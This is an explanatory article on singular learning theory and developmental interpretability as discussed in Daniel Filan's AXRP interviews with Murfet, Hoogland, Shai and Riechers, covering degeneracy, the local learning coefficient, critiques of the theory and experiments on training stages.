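# Daniel Filan's AXRP interviews on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability

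## The interviews and the ideas needed to follow them

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. Several central theorems of classical statistics fail for these models. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed SLT with students and collaborators over about twenty years. Since 2023 a small group of mathematicians and AI researchers has tried to apply it to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Their best-known programme is developmental interpretability, which *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) introduced as the study of how structure forms in neural networks.

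Three 2024 interviews from AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, give an accessible account of this work. Daniel Filan hosts the podcast, which has run since December 2020. He explains in *About* that researchers come on to discuss their papers, and that he tries to find out how the work might reduce the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe, one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential.

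Filan's usual method is to restate a theory in his own words and ask the guest what he has got wrong. He did this twice in a row in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, an interview about a branch of physics concerned with predicting random processes. His first summary was long and built around hidden Markov models (systems whose unseen state changes by chance and emits visible symbols). Riechers replied that such models are the answer to one question in the field, not its subject, and Filan then tried a second summary to see whether he had picked up any new misconceptions. This makes the interviews slow, but it brings out corrections that a prepared lecture might leave implicit. One of those corrections, on the word "symmetry", is important below.

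### Three conversations

The longest of the three is episode 31, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, from May 2024. In about two and a half hours, Filan asked Murfet about the mathematics, attempts to measure its quantities in real networks, rival theories of deep learning, hopes for alignment, and the worry that a better theory would also help people build more dangerous systems. Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, was careful to say that most of what he described was Watanabe's work and not his own.

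Episode 38.2, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, is from November 2024 and lasts 18 minutes. It is one of a series of short interviews that Filan recorded at the Bay Area Alignment Workshop. Hoogland is the executive director of Timaeus, a research organisation built around SLT. In the May episode, Murfet had mentioned a method, still in development, for measuring the complexity of one component of a network while holding the rest fixed, and by November Hoogland had results from it.

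Episode 36, with Shai and Riechers, came between them in September 2024 and spent a few minutes on SLT because Filan asked how their theory differed. Riechers told Filan that computational mechanics is a theory of prediction that applies regardless of which model does the predicting, whereas SLT is about how a particular parameterised model learns. He added that the way people apply SLT to ordinary network training sometimes confuses him. Shai, who said he had no expertise in the mathematics, thought the two groups were pursuing very similar questions from different starting points, with SLT starting from the learning process and computational mechanics from the inference that a finished model performs. Filan suggested that this made them "sort of dual". The two groups are also connected through Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who brought Murfet into alignment and co-wrote the paper that Shai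 and Riechers had come to discuss.

By September 2026 *AXRP* had reached episode 50, and no episode after Hoogland's was about SLT. Hoogland and Murfet appeared together in June 2025 in "Embryology of AI", an episode of *The Cognitive Revolution*.

### How Filan and Murfet came to the subject

Filan told Murfet that he first heard of singular learning theory (SLT) at an Effective Altruism Global conference, where he met "this guy called Jesse Hoogland", who was interested in a weird mathematical theory. Filan answered with something like "Follow your dreams." Then, at some point in 2023, SLT seemed to be all that anyone in his field talked about. He said, with some irony, that it was the key to everything and everyone was going to do it now. Several people had brought it up to him, including Quintin Pope, an earlier AXRP guest, and when Filan learned of a week of lectures that summer, he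 took the time off to go. The recordings are on YouTube, and Filan described himself in them as "some guy" asking "kind of basic questions".

Murfet cared about SLT before he cared about alignment. He trained in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, and spent years working on that and on logic. Two things persuaded him that deep learning might have scientific depth: AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and an early paper by Hestness and colleagues on scaling laws, the regular way networks improve with size and data. He looked for a way into the field that suited his training and opened Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. At first he thought its thesis, that geometry is useful for statistics, could not possibly be true. He put the book away and came back to it later.

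Gietelink Oldenziel then wrote to ask whether SLT could offer alignment anything. Murfet missed the first email, and when the question reached him, he said no. The alignment research that made sense to him as a mathematician, such as that of Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, looked far from statistical learning theory, and nobody knew whether the Bayesian learning in Watanabe's theorems resembled the way engineers train networks. He told Filan that he changed his mind more because of an inconsistency in his own beliefs than because of a new result. He had read Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on the problem of controlling machines, and had thought it serious but not pressing, because AI did not work. Later he came to believe that AI was going to work, but he did not connect the two beliefs until Gietelink Oldenziel pressed him. He also had a more personal reason: he had always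 seen mathematics as adding a brick to a wall that humanity builds over centuries, and that motive weakens if machines will soon lay the same brick for a few cents of electricity.

SLT predicts that a Bayesian learner can pass through distinct phases. By the middle of 2023, Murfet had sketched a proposal, by analogy with developmental biology, to use such phases to follow how structure grows in a network. He credits Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of his students with turning the sketch into an agenda. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden set it out in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* on 12 July 2023.

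The same four people formed the core team of Timaeus, which they began to plan in June 2023, the month the conference on SLT and alignment opened in Berkeley. They launched it publicly in late October (Hoogland, 2024, *Timaeus's First Four Months*). The organisation is named after the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements to the regular solids, a theory the founders call wrong but see as an early hint of how well mathematics describes nature. *Announcing Timaeus* reports a grant of $142,000 and describes the founders' plan to organise the study of training around phase transitions, which are abrupt shifts from one kind of solution to another. The founders acknowledged the plan's main weakness, which was that nobody yet knew how common these transitions were or whether they made a good target for alignment.

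Hoogland corrected Filan's impression that "developmental interpretability" and "SLT for alignment" were nearly synonyms. In developmental interpretability, researchers follow one network through training and study how the geometry around it changes. Researchers can also study how the geometry around a finished network changes when the data change, which might give information about how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Hoogland said this second line of work was only starting in late 2024. He also described a division of labour in which Murfet and his students concentrated on theory while Timaeus tried to get the tools working on large models quickly.

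That division did not last long. MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* records that Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. In mid-2026 he, Hoogland and van Wingerden joined researchers from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute in founding Resolution, a larger nonprofit. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and treats SLT as one of several theoretical approaches. It launched as Sequent but changed its name two weeks later because a start-up was already called that. *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* notes that the new name alludes, among other things, to resolution of singularities, the technique from algebraic geometry that Watanabe's proofs rely on.

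### Regular and singular models

A neural network computes its output from its input using a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Each complete list corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss at each point measures how badly the network with those weights fits the data. When Murfet discusses the shape of the loss, he means the population loss, which is the average loss over all the data the source could produce, not the loss on a particular finite sample.

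Engineers usually train a network by stochastic gradient descent, which starts somewhere in this space and takes many small steps downhill, each computed from a small batch of data. A Bayesian learner instead gives every point in the space a probability, which rises for weights that made the observed data likely and falls for those that did not. This assignment of probabilities is called the posterior. SLT is a theory about the posterior, and Filan repeatedly asks how far its results carry over to gradient descent.

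Classical statistics makes two assumptions that keep the posterior simple. As Murfet explained to Filan, the first is that the map from parameters to models is injective, so no two settings of the parameters describe the same probability distribution. The second is that any infinitesimal change of the parameters changes the distribution, which statisticians express by calling the Fisher information metric non-degenerate. A model that meets both conditions is called regular. Fitting a straight line is the standard example, since each pair of slope and intercept gives a different line and a small change to either one moves the line. A model can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose a model has one parameter *w* and predicts *w*³. Different values of *w* give different predictions, so the first condition holds, but the derivative of *w*³ is zero at *w* = 0, so the second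 fails there.

For regular models, the posterior approaches a bell-shaped distribution that narrows around the best parameter as data accumulate. Singular models violate one or both of the assumptions that make a model regular, so this description doesn't apply to them.

Neural networks are singular, which is easy to see in the many that use units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive signal through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If a unit has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3, a positive input *x* becomes 2*x* and then 6*x*. With incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 6, the result is again 6*x*. Multiplying the incoming weight by any positive number and dividing the outgoing weight by the same number doesn't change the network's behaviour, so there is a whole curve of equivalent settings. This freedom to move the parameters without changing what the model does is called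 degeneracy.

### Why symmetry is not enough

Rescaling alone might not seem important, since it works for every ReLU in every network, whatever the network has learned, and a mathematician could remove it by treating all the rescaled versions as one point. Filan saw this and offered Murfet a sharper account of what makes singular models interesting. At some parameter settings, he said, you can make either of two changes to the network without effect, but not both at once. At other settings, only one of the two changes has no effect. The set of equivalent settings is therefore not a smooth surface, and its shape differs from place to place.

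A network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates what he had in mind. It multiplies its input *x* by both weights, so its output is *abx*. If the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to *a*²*b*². This is zero whenever *a* = 0 or *b* = 0, so the perfect solutions form a cross made of the two axes. At the centre of the cross, changing either weight alone keeps the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. At the point *a* = 1, *b* = 0, only *a* can change without raising the loss.

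Murfet called the restatement mostly correct but said that "symmetry", its central word, was only a first approximation and "really not a sufficient concept". Degeneracy means being able to move in several directions from a point, and symmetry need not account for it. The little network is an example. It has the same rescaling symmetry as before, so multiplying *a* by some number and dividing *b* by it doesn't change the output. At the centre of the cross, where both weights are zero, rescaling moves nothing. Yet that point has the most ways to move, which someone who looked only at symmetries would miss.

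The correction matters for the whole programme. Symmetries like rescaling come from the architecture, so they carry no information about what a particular network has learned. Other degeneracies differ between regions of parameter space, and Murfet claims they differ because the solutions in those regions model the data in qualitatively different ways. If so, you can learn something about a solution by measuring its degeneracy. He calls the question of why Bayesian learning might prefer a more or a less degenerate solution "the heart of SLT".

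### Measuring degeneracy

In SLT, the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate a point in parameter space is. A lower LLC means more degeneracy, and so a simpler solution in the theory's sense. Murfet introduced it to Filan with an example unrelated to neural networks.

A model with ten parameters might have a loss that, near its minimum, is a sum of ten squares, one for each parameter. In this regular case, the minimum is a single point at the bottom of a bowl, and any step away from it raises the loss. The LLC is half the number of squares, 10/2 = 5. If only eight of the parameters appear, so that the loss is *x*₁² + … + *x*₈², the other two can take any value without changing the loss, and the minimum is a two-dimensional plane. At every point of that plane, the LLC is 8/2 = 4.

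The half comes from measuring how much of the nearby parameter space keeps the loss within a small tolerance of its minimum. Each squared parameter has to stay within roughly the square root of the tolerance, while a free parameter can vary without affecting the loss. If the tolerance is made a hundred times stricter, the range of each squared parameter shrinks by a factor of ten, so the acceptable volume shrinks by a factor of 10¹⁰ with ten squares but only 10⁸ with eight. The volume therefore scales as the fifth power of the tolerance with ten squares and the fourth power with eight, and these exponents are the LLCs.

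The extra room matters for a Bayesian learner because the posterior adds up probability over a whole region, not just at the single best point. Murfet asked Filan to picture a landscape with several minima at different heights. The lowest uses all ten squares, a slightly higher one uses nine, and a still higher one uses eight, so their LLCs are 5, 4½ and 4. The lowest minimum fits best but has the least room around it, so there is a tradeoff between accuracy and degeneracy. Which matters more depends on the amount of data, according to a formula for what Watanabe calls the free energy.

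Counting squares works only in a special case, and Murfet said that the theory does not define the LLC that way. The model that predicts *w*³ shows why. If the true value is zero, its loss is *w*⁶, which has no *w*² term to count. No direction is free either, since any change in *w* raises the loss. But the loss is so flat near zero that the acceptable region shrinks only as the sixth root of the tolerance, so the LLC is 1/6, compared with ½ for an ordinary square. This is why Hoogland, after describing the LLC to Filan as "effective dimensionality", immediately added that the real quantity is richer than that.

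Neural networks are seldom as tidy as either example, and near the end of the interview Murfet noticed that he had never said how to think about the LLC for them. He treats the loss as a set of constraints that the data impose on the weights. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only when every term is zero, so it expresses "and", as with the ten squares. A product is zero when any one factor is zero, so it expresses "or", as in the cross where *a* = 0 or *b* = 0. Geometers break complicated constraints into simple ones joined in these two ways. A network partway through training has met only some of the constraints in its data, and on Murfet's picture the geometry around it is complex in proportion to how much it has learned so far. He offered Filan this as a story about why the LLC ought to track learning. To test it, someone has to measure the LLC in a network and compare it with what the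 network can do.

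## What the mathematics proves and what Filan asks of it

Watanabe's theory connects the LLC to where a Bayesian learner's posterior concentrates and to how fast the learner's predictions improve with more data. Much of Filan's questioning in episode 31 is about whether either connection holds for a network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead.

### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, which is a probability for each parameter setting before any data arrive. It multiplies this by the probability that the setting gave to the data. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to a typical data point, the multiplier after *n* points is e^(−*n* × loss). A setting whose loss is much more than 1/*n* above the local minimum therefore keeps almost no weight. Most of a region's weight comes from settings within about 1/*n* of its minimum,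 and their volume shrinks like *n*^(−LLC), because the LLC is the exponent that relates volume to tolerance. Multiplying the two factors and taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy:

free energy = *n* × loss + LLC × log *n* + smaller terms

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula for the neighbourhood of a single solution. If one region's free energy is lower than another's by *d*, its share of the posterior is e^*d* times as large.

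Suppose that one region has a loss of 0.11 and an LLC of 4, while another has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5. The first is simpler and the second more accurate. With natural logarithms and without the smaller terms, their free energies are:

| Data points | Simpler region | More accurate region | Odds in the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 33.0 + 22.8 = 55.8 | 30.0 + 28.5 = 58.5 | about 15 to 1 for the simpler |
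| 647 | 71.2 + 25.9 = 97.1 | 64.7 + 32.4 = 97.1 | even |
| 2,000 | 220.0 + 30.4 = 250.4 | 200.0 + 38.0 = 238.0 | about 240,000 to 1 for the more accurate |

The posterior shifts from the simpler region to the one with lower loss because *n* grows much faster than log *n*. With enough data, even a small advantage in loss outweighs any disadvantage in LLC. In SLT this shift is a phase transition. Here it is fairly gradual, since the odds go from ten to one for the simpler region at about 360 data points to ten to one against it at about 910. If the gaps in loss and LLC were both ten times as large, the same reversal would happen more abruptly, between about 620 and 675. In a regular model every minimum has the same LLC, half the number of parameters, so there is no tradeoff between loss and LLC.

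Filan described a cartoon version he often sees, in which the posterior sits on a trefoil, then moves to a figure eight and finally to a circle as data accumulate. Murfet agreed, adding that the solution becomes more complex but more accurate with each move. If two solutions have the same loss, however, more data favour the simpler one more strongly. With LLCs of 4 and 5, the odds in its favour are *n* to 1 after *n* data points.

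Murfet cautioned that the formula is an approximation for large *n*, and that the terms it leaves out might prevent the phase transitions from happening in a real system, or even in a toy one. The formula gives researchers a reason to look for transitions, but they still have to check whether they occur. He said that until recently there had been few compelling examples.

### Wide networks and starting weights

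Filan compared SLT with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a theory of extremely wide networks. If the random starting weights are chosen suitably, each weight hardly moves during training as the width goes to infinity. The network then behaves like linear regression on a fixed, infinite list of features.

Murfet said the study of this limit was probably the main success of deep learning theory, because engineers use it to choose learning rates and other settings. But he doubted that it describes training beyond the early phase. Researchers can add corrections for finite width, and he thought the results were valuable but less rigorous than SLT and aimed at different questions. He stressed that this was an outsider's impression, and he expected the two theories to connect eventually.

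Whether the NTK picture applies depends partly on the scale of the starting weights. Filan's example was the deep linear network, a stack of matrices with no nonlinear units such as ReLUs between them. If the starting weights vary widely, a good solution lies nearby and training proceeds much as the NTK describes. If they are all close to zero, training jumps from plateau to plateau and the network learns new features. This distinction is central in other theories too. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists "lazy vs. rich learning" and small initialisation among the limits that have proved useful.

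In Bayesian accounts of training, people often treat the distribution of starting weights as the prior. But the prior affects the free energy only through a term that does not grow with *n*, so Filan asked whether SLT would have any implications for initialisation.

Murfet said he had not thought about it, but guessed that the constant might be enough. The constant makes no difference when *n* is very large, but it was "not insignificant" at the *n* he and his colleagues used in their experiments on a toy network. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula in which each region's constant includes minus the logarithm of its share of the prior. If the prior gave the more accurate region in the example about seven times less weight, that region's free energy would rise by 2. The switch would then come near *n*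 = 878 instead of 647, so a learner with 700 data points would favour the simpler region. At *n* = 2,000 it would still strongly favour the more accurate one.

This shows how a prior can delay a transition, but not why small starting weights should lead to a different kind of learning. A starting point for SGD is also not the same as a prior.

Filan also suggested that the constant could easily matter more than another of the smaller terms, which grows only like log log *n*. Murfet was less sure. The size of the log log *n* term depends on a whole number called the multiplicity, which reflects extra room that the LLC does not measure. For instance, in the two-weight network whose perfect solutions form a cross, the LLC is ½ everywhere on the cross, but the multiplicity is 2 at the centre and 1 elsewhere. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi has calculated the multiplicity for deep linear networks.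 As Murfet remembered the result, it rises and falls by larger and larger amounts as the network gets deeper, and he did not know why.

### Does degeneracy explain generalisation?

A network generalises if it does well on data it was not trained on. Classical intuition is that a model with far more parameters than data points should fit the noise and generalise badly, yet such neural networks often generalise well. Some SLT enthusiasts offer the quick explanation that degeneracy reduces the number of parameters that matter. Filan said people tell this story when they feel "excitable", and asked what actually follows from the theory.

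The mathematical result applies to a learner that doesn't settle on one network. For each input, it averages the predictions of every parameter setting, weighted by the posterior. Its error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the true ones. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains that when the number of data points *n* is large, this error exceeds the best achievable value by approximately LLC/*n* on average. With an LLC of 5 and 2,000 data points, the excess is about 0.0025, and doubling the data halves it.

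A regular model with a million parameters has an LLC of 500,000. A singular model of the same size can have a far smaller LLC, in which case it needs far less data to reach the same error.

A single run of SGD, by contrast, produces one setting of the weights, and engineers measure its test error on fresh data. Nobody can compute the full Bayesian average for a large network. Murfet said that another quantity in the theory, the Gibbs generalisation error, is closer to test error because it concerns single settings drawn from the posterior. If the endpoints of many SGD runs were distributed like the posterior, their average test error might follow the same law. He did not know whether they were distributed that way, and said nobody had made the connection.

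Filan's question came from *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), a post by Joar Skalse, who had attended the 2023 workshop on SLT. Skalse argued that the theory does not explain generalisation in neural networks, even granting that they learn in a Bayesian way. Among other things, he criticised an earlier post by Hoogland, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, which attributed generality to "a kind of internal model selection" that favours simpler functions.

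Skalse's main argument was a counterexample, a model with fifteen parameters that can represent any polynomial of degree four or less:

*f*(*x*) = θ₁*x*⁴ + θ₂θ₃*x*³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆*x*² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀*x* + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only data point is *x* = 1, *y* = 1. The constant function 1 and *x*⁴ both fit it, though most people would call the constant simpler. To get *x*⁴, the model only needs θ₁ = 1 and a zero somewhere in each of the longer products, which leaves a lot of freedom in the weights. The constant leaves less, because it needs five weights that multiply to 1. Skalse concluded that degeneracy would push this learner towards the more complicated function, *x*⁴.

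A low LLC therefore means that a function is simple for a particular model to represent, which need not match what people mean by simple. Skalse thought that the two probably do go together in neural networks, but he argued that the explanation would then lie in how networks map weights to functions, and SLT takes that mapping as given. He added that the puzzle is why networks generalise so well from limited data, since classical theory already guarantees that any well-behaved learner will generalise with unlimited data.

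In the comments Murfet wasn't sure that the LLCs in this example were what Skalse said. His doubt was reasonable, because once the data fix all five coefficients, each product that must vanish adds ½ to the LLC, just as a single weight would, so only its multiplicity favours *x*⁴. But Murfet granted that one could build the kind of model Skalse needed. He wrote that SLT comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on the data people care about. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also accepted that some popular writing about SLT had misled people on this point, and said that he saw the theory's value in phase transitions and emerging structure instead.

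On the podcast, Murfet defended a testable claim that is much more modest than an explanation of generalisation. Suppose that at some point in training a network could improve in either of two ways, one of which lowers the loss more but adds more complexity. If researchers can estimate the LLCs, they can use the free energy formula to work out which way a Bayesian learner would go, then check whether SGD goes the same way. He said it seemed to in the toy network. He was less hopeful about comparing solutions that lie far apart, where the outcome depends on the whole course of training.

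### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Skalse was not worried about treating SGD as Bayesian, because he thought experiments had shown the two were quite similar. Murfet, who defends the theory, thought the gap was wider. The posterior changes with the number of data points and SGD with the number of steps, and it isn't clear how data points correspond to steps. Murfet told Filan that expecting SGD to have similar transitions was "not a theoretically justified step", and he did not think a proof was near. In their version of this idea, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, Chen and colleagues propose that a phase transition of the posterior is behind each sudden change in SGD training.

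Murfet's best argument for the link came from deep linear networks. When their starting weights are small, SGD first approximates its target crudely with a low-rank matrix, then raises the rank step by step. He said this is exactly the SLT story of moving through solutions of increasing complexity, so anyone who believes that ordinary networks learn in a similar way has already accepted much of that story. But he acknowledged that the evidence even for deep linear networks was mostly empirical, and that extending it to other networks was a big leap.

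This step confused Riechers in episode 36, although he called SLT "a genuine mathematical theory" that would probably yield something useful about inference. If SLT and computational mechanics are dual, as Filan suggested, the gap is a problem only for SLT, because the results of computational mechanics about good prediction don't depend on how the predictor was trained. But Shai noted that Riechers had begun to extend computational mechanics to learning.

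Murfet expected the question to seem "a little bit academic" if experiments kept succeeding. The LLC also describes how the loss changes when someone perturbs the weights, which is worth knowing however a network was trained. This is a good reason to measure the LLC, but it doesn't show that the theorems apply to the network. On this basis, a researcher can say that a solution has become more complex, but cannot infer its test error from LLC/*n*.

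Theorists have since made some progress on the gap. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the LLC helps determine how easily the weights can spread. It concludes that SGD settles locally into a tempered version of the posterior, which rescales probabilities according to which regions SGD can reach. The derivation assumes large batches and an LLC that is roughly constant nearby. The second assumption tends to be true away from phase transitions, so the result applies more to the periods between transitions than to the transitions themselves.

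*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies an idealised form of SGD whose noise is equally strong in every direction. If the learning rate is very small and the weights already fit the data perfectly, they should drift towards more degenerate solutions, with a pull that grows without limit as they get close. In the network whose solutions form a cross, the weights should wander along one arm until they reach the centre and then stay there. Larsson derives this limiting behaviour but does not prove that the process converges to it. The result also requires a loss without the kinks that ReLUs produce, and it assumes a fixed dataset, whereas SLT describes what happens as data accumulate. Because it compares only solutions with equal loss, it doesn't cover the tradeoff between simplicity and accuracy that drives the posterior's jumps.

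Researchers who use SLT are still cautious about the link between Bayesian learning and SGD training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only "conjecturally related" to the stages people see in SGD training.

### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, leaves SGD aside and asks whether the theorems describe even Bayesian learning in networks of realistic size. He accepts that Watanabe's formula is accurate for any given network with enough data. But in the worst case, the amount needed grows exponentially with a power of the number of parameters, and no real dataset could come close. He calls such a guarantee "true but boring" for realistic models.

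He also points out that the theorems require an exact singularity, which the slightest imperfection can destroy. For example, the one-parameter model that predicts *w*³ has a loss of *w*⁶ and an LLC of 1/6. If a small flaw adds 10⁻⁸*w*² to the loss, the added term is the larger one very close to zero, so the LLC becomes ½. But the added term is larger only where *w* is below 0.01 and the loss is around 10⁻¹² or less, and detecting it would take something like 10¹² data points. With fewer, the region still behaves as if its LLC were 1/6. Any practical measurement therefore differs from the theorem's value, and is more useful.

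Vaintrob offers two examples in which he thinks the theory fails. One is a network that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. An analysis borrowed from physics predicts its free energy well, but the leading term comes from the distribution of weights across many neurons, not from a singularity. That term isn't a rational number, whereas an LLC must be.

The other is the approximation of a large matrix by a product of two smaller ones. SLT works well here if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks they shrink gradually instead, and Vaintrob finds that the SLT approximation gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong. He only outlines this calculation.

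Vaintrob still praises several of Timaeus's experiments. They measure how a network responds when its weights are perturbed or its data change, which he describes as thermodynamic. Physicists have long used thermodynamic quantities of this kind, such as heat capacity and susceptibility, and they don't depend on singularities.

Murfet had answered part of this in 2023, in his exchange with Skalse. He wrote that whether a large-*n* formula works at ordinary *n* was an empirical question, and that the free energy formula had done surprisingly well at low *n* in the toy network. He left open whether it would do so for large language models. He had also told Filan that the LLC would be worth measuring without the theorems, so he and Vaintrob disagree less about the measurements than about what explains them. On the explanation, Vaintrob makes the testable claim that, in the cases people care about,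 LLC estimates do not level off as SLT predicts when the amount of data grows.

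## What experiments show about stages in training

The loss curve of a large language model usually falls smoothly, without the plateaus and sudden drops that the term "phase transition" suggests. Filan raised this with Murfet in episode 31. Filan said that sharp drops appear in toy settings but not in general, and asked whether phase transitions are relevant to real deep learning or "just a theoretical curiosity about the Bayesian theory".

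Murfet thought this a reasonable question and said that his own group had been sceptical a year earlier. He considered the match between the theory and Bayesian phase transitions quite solid in toy models. In transformers (the type of network behind language models) with about three million parameters, he and his colleagues had seen training divide into stages. For very large models, he said, nobody knew. The claim about small transformers is also a weaker kind of claim than the one about toy models, because it concerns SGD training rather than the posterior.

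### Estimating the LLC

Murfet's group looks for transitions by tracking the LLC. If the posterior moves to a different kind of solution, the LLC should change quickly compared with its usual drift. But mathematicians can derive the LLC exactly for only a few kinds of model, so researchers have to estimate it. Lau and colleagues do this by disturbing the weights and seeing how much the loss rises:

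1. Record the loss at the network's current weights.
2. Move the weights slightly downhill on a small batch of data, as in ordinary training.
3. Pull them slightly back towards where they started, so that they stay near the same solution, and add random noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, throw away the early part and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract the original loss and multiply the difference by *n*/log *n*, where *n* is the number of data points.

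Steps 2 and 3 are stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). With the right amount of noise, SGLD samples nearby weight settings roughly in proportion to their probability under a flattened posterior, in which each data point counts 1/log *n* as much as usual.

The example of a loss that is a sum of ten squares shows why this works. Under the flattened posterior, each square adds (log *n*)/(2*n*) to the loss on average, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing, however much it varies. The ten squares together add 5(log *n*)/*n*, which is about 0.0046 with 10,000 data points. Multiplying by *n*/log *n* gives 5, which is the LLC.

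In practice, researchers tune these settings by hand. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight separate SGLD runs of 4,000 steps for each estimate and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each run. After a calibration sweep, it used a multiplier of 30 in step 5. All the estimates for one training run took about an hour on one of Google's AI chips.

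Filan doubted that the method could scale, because exploring the neighbourhood of a point is easy with a few parameters but should get harder with many. Murfet replied that he had been "extremely pessimistic" too, and still didn't expect anyone to model the posterior of a large network accurately. His colleague Susan Wei and his student Edmund Lau tried SGLD anyway. Murfet now thinks the LLC might depend on features of the posterior so robust that even a crude sampler can detect them.

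Researchers can check LLC estimates on deep linear networks, because Aoyagi has worked out their true learning coefficients. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and found that the estimates closely followed the theoretical values. In a small ReLU network, estimates from SGLD also agreed almost exactly with those from a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. However, Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the perfect solutions, and Furman and Lau measured the LLC at one solution picked at random. They expected the two values to be close but did not know whether they were.

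The accuracy of the estimates also depends on tuning. Lau and colleagues warn that the right step size varies between models and even between regions of the same model. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, found that samplers that adapt their steps give better estimates.

Other checks have been less reassuring. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) estimated the LLC for products of two matrices of varying rank. The results followed the shape of the predicted curve, but at full rank the fitted curve gives about 4,440, while the theoretical value is 5,000. Estimates for polynomial regression were also too low. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes the model singular, but this can't be right, since two polynomials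 that agree on an interval agree everywhere. More likely, high powers of *x* are so similar on the interval that some combinations of coefficients hardly affect the loss, and the estimator treats them as free. Vaintrob's point about imperfect singularities also applies here.

Murfet told Filan that the absolute values of the estimates for language models were most likely wrong, but he had more faith in changes in the estimates. When a deep linear network raises its rank during training, the estimate jumps as expected from the known geometry, so he thinks that jumps in other networks probably also reflect something real. He also said that deep linear networks are less degenerate than ordinary networks in some important ways, so this inference is reasonable but not secure.

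### Polygons in a toy model

The toy network that Chen and colleagues studied must compress six numbers into two and then reconstruct them. Only one of the six is non-zero at a time, which lets the network store more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition. Each input's two weights define an arrow in the plane. In the main solutions, the tips of these arrows form regular polygons, such as a hexagon that represents all six inputs or a pentagon that leaves one out.

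The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. The LLC rises by 1.5 because representing the sixth input constrains three more parameters, two weights and a bias. Chen and colleagues used the free energy formula to predict that the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 data points. When they sampled from the posterior with a more careful method than SGLD, they saw the switch between 600 and 700. This supports Murfet's remark to Skalse that the formula works well at low *n*, at least in a network with 18 parameters.

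They also trained the network by SGD, including 400 runs that started from samples of the posterior at 100 data points. The loss tended to plateau at the values for the known polygons, and the estimated LLC rose each time the loss dropped. But none of their SGD runs went from pentagon to hexagon, the transition they had confirmed in the posterior. They suggest that this transition may be very unlikely at any given step of SGD. The posterior can shift its weight between distant regions, whereas SGD has to travel from one to the other.

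Most of the transitions that SGD did make were between variants of the square, and some were from square to pentagon. According to the paper, all but two of these probably have a Bayesian counterpart. So the experiment shows that the same solutions matter in both kinds of learning, but it is weaker evidence that the transitions match. The estimator also gave negative values for the most degenerate solutions, even though an LLC can't be negative. Its estimates still put the solutions in the right order.

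### Stages in a small language model

Murfet's evidence from transformers came from a paper he called *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A post that accompanied the first version, *stagewise development in neural networks*, announced that in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict what follows, emerges in "discrete, interpretable developmental stages". The current version, from August 2025, is titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* and makes a more cautious claim. Its abstract offers "suggestive evidence" that degeneracy and development are linked.

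The language model in the study has about three million parameters and consists mainly of two layers of attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. It learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in varied text. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training, drew a boundary wherever the estimate levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model between the boundaries.

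| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It starts to use position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears |
| 17,000 onwards | No significant change found |

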